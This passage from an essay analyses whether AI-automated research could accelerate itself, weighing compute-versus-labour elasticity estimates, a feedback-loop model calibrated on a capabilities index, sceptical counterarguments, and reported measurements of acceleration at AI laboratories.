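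The estimates conflict because they measure different things. The first counts raw computing power. As it got cheaper, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, so they seemed to be replacing labour with computing power. The second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. These became more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research money on them, which suggests that they could not easily use labour instead.

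If a laboratory's computing power is fixed and the elasticity is above 1, more AI researchers can make up for the lack of experiments, and progress can accelerate if the returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research output however many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one sufficiently easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also produce explosive progress.

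The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

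The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their theory, values above and below 1 lead to different conclusions.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth the size of the largest ones is as informative as a full-size one, the same computers can run a thousand tests instead of one. However, a fixed advantage only raises the limit. To stay ahead of it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. There is some evidence of this in the TasteVal study, where the best models' computing advantage over experts doubled about every three months. But the study used small problems with quick feedback, and ideas that work on them may not work at the scale of a leading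 model.

An elasticity of exactly 0 is also hard to believe. It would mean that AI assistance could speed up research only by providing more experiments or making better use of them. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, which suggests that extra cognitive work has some value. A bottleneck could still become serious later. For example, the first million AI researchers might find many ways to save computing power, and the next million far fewer.

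### Whether AI research is accelerating

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a way to compare these theories with what is happening now. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They argue that even fully automated research might not cause an intelligence explosion if discoveries get harder quickly enough or something else becomes scarce, whereas I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

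Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find further improvements, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. The economists calculate the strength of the second loop by multiplying the effects along it. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 2%. The loop then speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 2 = 1%. If the direct effect of earlier discoveries adds another 0.2%, the total is 1.2%, and progress accelerates because the pace of discovery rises by more than the 1% improvement in algorithms. If each 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by only 1%, the total would be 0.7%, and percentage growth would slow.

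To apply the model, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each additional point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, productivity would have to at least quadruple, but at 9% per point it would grow to only about 2.4 times its starting level.

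On these numbers, the loop isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule it out in the near future. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, similarly warn that the calibration is "very loose" and that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming. Whitfill is also one of the two economists who produced the conflicting estimates for experiments.

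The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He refers to the same economic model, but the economists' figures imply that the effect of each point needs to be only about 1.7 times as large. The gap between these two readings of one model is a reason not to rely on either number. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology, so he is arguing against a sudden explosion, not against AI surpassing people.

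Anthropic says that delegating work to AI is speeding up its development of new models. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. METR later estimated, in an assessment covering October, that the pace had roughly doubled. The two findings may be compatible, since METR's plausible range includes much less than a doubling and the pace may have changed between the assessments.

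Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much AI has to improve to double research productivity. Even a clear doubling wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because AI might make research twice as fast once and then have little further effect. The economists estimate that the loop can sustain itself if the doubling takes about five points on the index, but not if it takes eight.

Laboratories are also spending more on AI, which makes the comparison harder. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure how much research that spending produced. If progress speeds up only while laboratories keep adding money and chips, the acceleration isn't self-sustaining.

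Outsiders can't separate these effects without knowing how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories and how much each laboratory spends on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. The most important number in Tadepalli's model currently comes partly from the prices of publicly available AI systems, which may lag behind the systems that leading companies use internally.

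This is also hard to apply to science as a whole. The economists distinguish between narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broader abilities, which make it useful elsewhere. The loop could become strong enough in AI research without AI improving equally in other fields. A chemist might then get many more AI assistants for the same money, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at chemistry.
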